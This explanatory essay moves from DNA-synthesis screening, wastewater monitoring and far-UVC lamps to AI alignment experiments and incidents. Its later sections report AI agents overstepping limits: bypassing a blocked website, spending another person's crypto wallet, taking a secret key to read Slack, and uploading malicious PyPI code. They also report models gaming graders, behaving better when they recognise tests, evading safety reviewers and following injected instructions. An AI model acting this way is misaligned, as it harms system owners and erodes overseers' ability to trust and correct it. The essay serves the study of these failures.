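American rules may spread screening beyond the United States, because foreign companies want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this could achieve more than diplomacy. IFP gives the example of a German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. However, a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, and those without American customers would not have this incentive.

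### What screening costs

Screening software is cheap, and some of it is free. Checking customers costs more, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer without reducing accuracy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The estimated benefits depend on a guess about how many pandemics screening would prevent. Screening would cost more than it saved if it prevented less than about 29% of the harm the analysts assumed it would.

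DNA manufacturers mostly support mandatory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for it. With a mandate, companies that already screen would no longer lose business to rivals that don't.

That is also a reason for some suspicion, since established companies sometimes welcome rules that keep out new competitors. Hopkins counts this among the risks policymakers must manage. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) calls the worry largely unpersuasive, because the market has many competitors, cheap screening tools exist, and regulators can adapt the rules to different kinds of business. This seems right as long as NIST keeps verifying inexpensive software. If the agency approved only a few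 costly products, small suppliers would have good reason to complain.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports three American specialists' reactions to the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but expected it to create an enormous amount of work for universities' biosafety officers. Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part in time. Gigi Gronvall was concerned that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in use.

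Screening of DNA orders should affect most biologists little, since few of them order sequences resembling those of a dangerous pathogen. A false alarm usually delays one order, while a mistaken classification under the July 2026 pathogen policy can delay a whole project.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the germ

Gronvall considered screening necessary but only one of many tools, partly because biologists can alter germs without ordering synthetic DNA. She wanted more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help in a pandemic of any origin. Wastewater monitoring and germicidal light appeal to both communities for the same reason.

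Infected people shed traces of many viruses into the sewers, often before they feel ill, so a single sample can reveal infections among thousands of people. The best evidence for wastewater monitoring comes from polio outbreaks, not controlled trials. In 2013 Israeli officials found poliovirus in sewage before anyone had become paralyzed. They vaccinated around a million children, and no cases of paralysis followed.

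After a young man in Rockland County, New York, developed paralysis from polio in 2022, scientists tested stored sewage and found the virus in samples taken several weeks before he fell ill. Officials had collected the samples to monitor Covid, and nobody had tested them for polio until he was paralyzed.

Standard tests find only the germs they are designed to look for, so they could easily miss an engineered virus. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample and search it for anything new or artificial. This is expensive because a respiratory virus that has just started to spread makes up a minute share of that material. Monitoring also helps only if officials act on the results. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat Covid as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring systems, and they discuss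 how to fund and govern a better system.

Germicidal light can work before anyone has identified the germ. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet can hurt skin and eyes, so building managers usually keep it near the ceiling or inside ventilation units. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength and hardly penetrates living tissue, so far-UVC lamps should be able to treat the air in an occupied room as long as people's exposure stays within safety limits.

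Far-UVC lamps are very effective against airborne germs. In 2022, Eadie and colleagues sprayed bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that five lamps reduced the number of live bacteria by 98.4%. Ventilation alone would have needed another 184 air changes an hour to do the same. In 2024, Buonanno and colleagues found that four lamps reduced the amount of infectious mouse virus in the air by 99.8% in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages.

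The evidence that germicidal light prevents disease is more mixed, and much of it concerns an older kind of lamp. Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals caught tuberculosis when the air was untreated, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. In 2025, Shoubridge and colleagues reported a much smaller effect from a randomized trial in four Australian care homes. Residents had about 9% fewer respiratory infections while the lamps were running, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In a secondary analysis, the reduction was about 12%.

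Those two results are compatible, because a lamp cleans the air only in the room where it hangs. The guinea pigs breathed only air from the ward, while the residents could also catch infections from a nearby visitor or in a room without a lamp. Far-UVC might do better in the care homes because it can treat the air directly between two people. But it can produce small amounts of ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms with these lamps still need fresh air.

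## Experiments in AI alignment

In 2021, Crawford doubted that anyone could make AI safe before it existed. Rohin Shah replied that researchers could test alignment proposals on existing systems. He added in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* that alignment matters for those systems too, and that people get chances to make mistakes with them and correct course. He was willing to set this second point aside because he thought even theory without experiments would be hard but not hopeless.

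The blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies answered Crawford differently, arguing that engineers may not be able to add safety at the end. The blogger compared humanity to passengers on a rocket that is still being built and might take off as soon as it is finished, so somebody has to install life support before then.

Shah was right that experiments were possible. AI companies now run thousands of them before each release. It is less clear how well the results predict what a model will do outside the test, or what a much stronger model will do.

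### When models recognize a test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people they work for. After the training, the models took fewer covert actions in tests. But when the researchers compared the models' behavior with and without the thought that they were being tested, they found that the thought itself reduced covert actions. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some of the measured improvement may therefore come from models noticing the test.

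A model's ability to recognize tests could greatly distort their results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, recognizes half of all tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes one. It will misbehave in 5% of tests. If training then teaches it to recognize 95% of tests and changes nothing else, its rate of misbehavior will fall tenfold in tests, to 0.5%, but stay at 10% in real use.

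Nobody knows how close real models come to this. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found in 2026 that when openly available reasoning models wrote that they were probably in a test, this had little effect on what they did next. Aranguri and Bloom found that year that such remarks were correlated with safer behavior in several models and, in one of them, Kimi K2.5, caused more refusals. Other researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested, so reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal that it has recognized a test.

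### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can also make a model misbehave without meaning to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the wider misbehavior didn't appear. The code was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code.

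Companies train AI models on huge numbers of programming tasks, some of which accidentally reward cheating. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers tested the effects of this in a realistic setting. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became misaligned in other ways. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks by itself as an agent.

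Several remedies have worked on models like these. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign a model that narrow training had misaligned. The Anthropic researchers got good results from more varied safety training. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared, presumably because cheating no longer implied that the model was a bad assistant.

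Changing the pace of training has been less successful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule but found no version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better in general. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly, so developers may eventually foresee some of the damage.

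So engineers can repair at least some kinds of misalignment late in the process, which is more encouraging than the rocket analogy. But the researchers in these experiments caused the problem themselves and knew where to look for it.

### GPT-6 Astra before release

The largest published set of before-and-after results comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a document in which a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model. OpenAI compared Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran most of these tests without the extra safeguards that protect its products, and the first three figures are for the models' highest reasoning effort:

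| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
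| Falsified data in a research task set by Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Did something seriously objectionable in simulated company coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |

A company can make a model pass a particular test by training it on similar questions, so it matters when OpenAI wrote the tests. It built the first two only after it had finished training Astra. It designed the third after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Sol cheated by going after the second flag in more than half of its attempts. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned exercise only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI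 had penalized cheating when training Astra on other tasks, but says it hadn't built any exercises to prepare the model for this test.

The last row of the table comes from the most realistic test. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model redo the final step while another AI system imitated the software tools. Astra did something seriously objectionable 34 times and Sol 73 times, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running program and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra didn't improve on Sol in every respect, since it set off more warnings for searching for passwords and keys.

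Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. This is fairly reassuring, though the models could have recognized some tests without writing that down.

Outside evaluators were more doubtful. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo also had only three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it measured, including the 0.17% in the table, were weak evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

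The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. In some of the 60, it invented identities and made useful contributions to other people's software to win enough trust to slip in malicious code. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know whether it would act the same way in a real one.

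A clear instruction therefore prevented nearly all the attacks. But the rate had been zero with OpenAI's own planted target, and it was 12% in a fairly similar exercise from another evaluator. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to stress that a test without failures doesn't show the model is reliable elsewhere.

### What happened outside the tests

The most direct check on these experiments is what AI agents have done to real systems. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents doing things nobody had authorized by October 16, 2026. The cases date from January to October 6. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found out about them months later.

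In one case, an agent tried to get hospital data from a government website, which blocked its request. The agent found a way around the block and downloaded 24 years of records. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet during testing and used it to pay for something it needed. Both models had written out reasoning about whether their actions were ethical, and the second concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

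The hospital case also suggests how such behavior can arise. OpenAI used another AI model to grade the agent's work, and the grader marked some of the responses obtained this way as correct. Yoshua Bengio argues that a grader that fails to detect cheating rewards it, making the model more likely to cheat again. The Anthropic researchers had deliberately produced a similar effect in 2025.

The 19 cases are probably only part of the total. By September 26, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Such counts also depend on who looks for incidents and who publishes them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected 24 incidents from public documents for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system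 cards and three from OpenAI. This difference may reflect how much each company discloses more than how its models behave.

Anthropic's experience is the clearest example of a test that gave no warning. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that in tests the model behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than every other earlier Claude model. The next month, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems during a hacking exercise.

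Anthropic later published an assessment of this incident and three others, each involving a different Claude model. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.

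Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first mostly accepted this. Its researchers then reran the model from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be doing harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

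The other models responded better. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that it lacked permission. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that the systems were real, but it kept going in most reruns.

Anthropic built its first hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced its biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement. But in a broader behavioral audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than one of its Opus models.

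These events support Shah's claim that people get chances to correct course, at least while the harm is this limited. Within months, both companies had built tests from the incidents and trained models that did much better on those tests, but they learned what to test from accidents. It's also too early to say how Astra has behaved in real use, because most of the published cases happened before its release and OpenAI has often needed two or three months to find new ones.

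### What the safeguards cost

Both companies think that their usual safeguards would have stopped the worst of this. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the protections on its products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the filters that stop dangerous actions by its coding agent would have blocked two of them. The companies had left such protections off to measure what the models could do. Anthropic adds that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. Containing a model during such tests is much easier than making the model itself harmless.

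Companies have also measured the drawbacks of filters better than those of other safeguards. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a system that checks a model's inputs and outputs for signs of weapons-related requests. It cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. Running the model took 23.7% more computing power, and the system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A version from January 2026 needed far less computing power and refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

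Published accounts of the tradeoffs in alignment itself are less precise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever it uses tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Safer models can refuse either more or fewer harmless requests. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

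A simple rule can greatly improve a badly behaved model. In the simulated office work, OpenAI gave each model a list of actions that needed the user's approval, such as making a purchase. This reduced Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but interrupted the user more often. It reduced Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate without the rule was still lower than Sol's with it, so training achieved more than supervision in this case.

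### Whether success will carry over to stronger models

People worried about extinction can accept all of these results and still object that the experiments tested the wrong systems. A method that works on Astra might fail on a superintelligent model, and that failure might leave nobody able to correct the method and try again.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's new safeguards. But he argued that if a model will get around restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task, making this happen less often doesn't remove the underlying tendency.

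Some evidence from present models already supports this worry. Safety training on chat didn't carry over to agents in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, and Mythos 5 did well in its audit but later did badly in a situation the auditors hadn't imagined. More capable models may also recognize tests more often, so the tests could become less informative as the need for them grows.

A model can become better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released. It misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did. A critic in the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* saw a similar danger in a model that becomes smarter and misbehaves less often but gets better at hiding what it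 does.

The main reply is that every new model is a test of the methods developed on the last one, and so far those methods have mostly continued to work. Astra is more capable than Sol and behaves better on nearly every measure, including tests written after its training. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its models since the Claude 4 series. If alignment became harder with every increase in ability, we would expect newer models to behave worse.

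That is good evidence about the next model and much weaker evidence about a superintelligent one. The improvement also happened while people could read the records, find the mistakes and retrain the models, so it doesn't show how the methods would work on a system that could stop people from correcting it.

If this is right, alignment research needs time, which is an argument for targeted restraint. Anthropic says the difficulty of building tests that predict real behavior is one reason it supports pacing frontier AI. OpenAI has already slowed down for similar reasons. Before Astra's release, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused the model's training for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run until new safeguards were in place, as quoted on thezvi.

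If a company trains a new model every six months and takes three months to find incidents involving the last one, half of each cycle passes before anyone can learn from them. A longer cycle or a faster search would help. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed one of the four incidents. It then used software and Claude to scan about 481 million and found no others as serious. This kind of search is a specific safety measure that shortens the delay without slowing development.

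Because these experiments take hours or weeks, researchers could also do a lot of work during a pause of even a few months. Gan had to guess how much each month of research would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and these results can't replace that guess because they measure how much a model's behavior improved from one version to the next. They also don't support slowing down any technology except AI.

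### Whether alignment work speeds up AI

Some people have the opposite worry, that alignment research succeeds too well as engineering. Michael Nielsen argues that obedient systems are easier to sell, and the industry's history supports this. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model on people's ratings of its answers, partly as alignment research. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT later that year.

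OpenAI also presents alignment as a reason to hand over more work. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company calls Astra its most aligned model and tells customers that they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". The extra delegation could cancel out the safety benefit. In the coding simulation, Sol behaved in seriously objectionable ways about 2.1 times as often as Astra. If people trusted Astra more and so gave it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks as Sol, the total number of serious cases would rise.

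One answer is that companies sell models without waiting for alignment. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol even though, in a later OpenAI test without its safeguards, the model tried to get around nearly two-thirds of the warnings. Without alignment research, customers would probably have had a similar product that behaved worse. The objection would be stronger if companies refused to release models like Sol, because better alignment would then make those releases possible.

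Much alignment work also makes AI development slower or more expensive. Altman told Heath that OpenAI had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring, which left less for training. Searching hundreds of millions of records for misbehavior doesn't make a model better at its job, and a test can lead a company to postpone a release. Training a model to do what its users want, by contrast, is much more likely to increase sales. Someone who worries about acceleration could therefore prioritize testing, monitoring and secure test environments, much as Nielsen recommends.

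Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research has accelerated AI, so people have to judge the size of the effect. They also disagree about whether this is bad. Someone who thinks that stronger AI is the main danger has to weigh the acceleration against the benefit of the research. Crawford, who regards safety as part of progress, would count both the added safety and the added usefulness of a system as gains.
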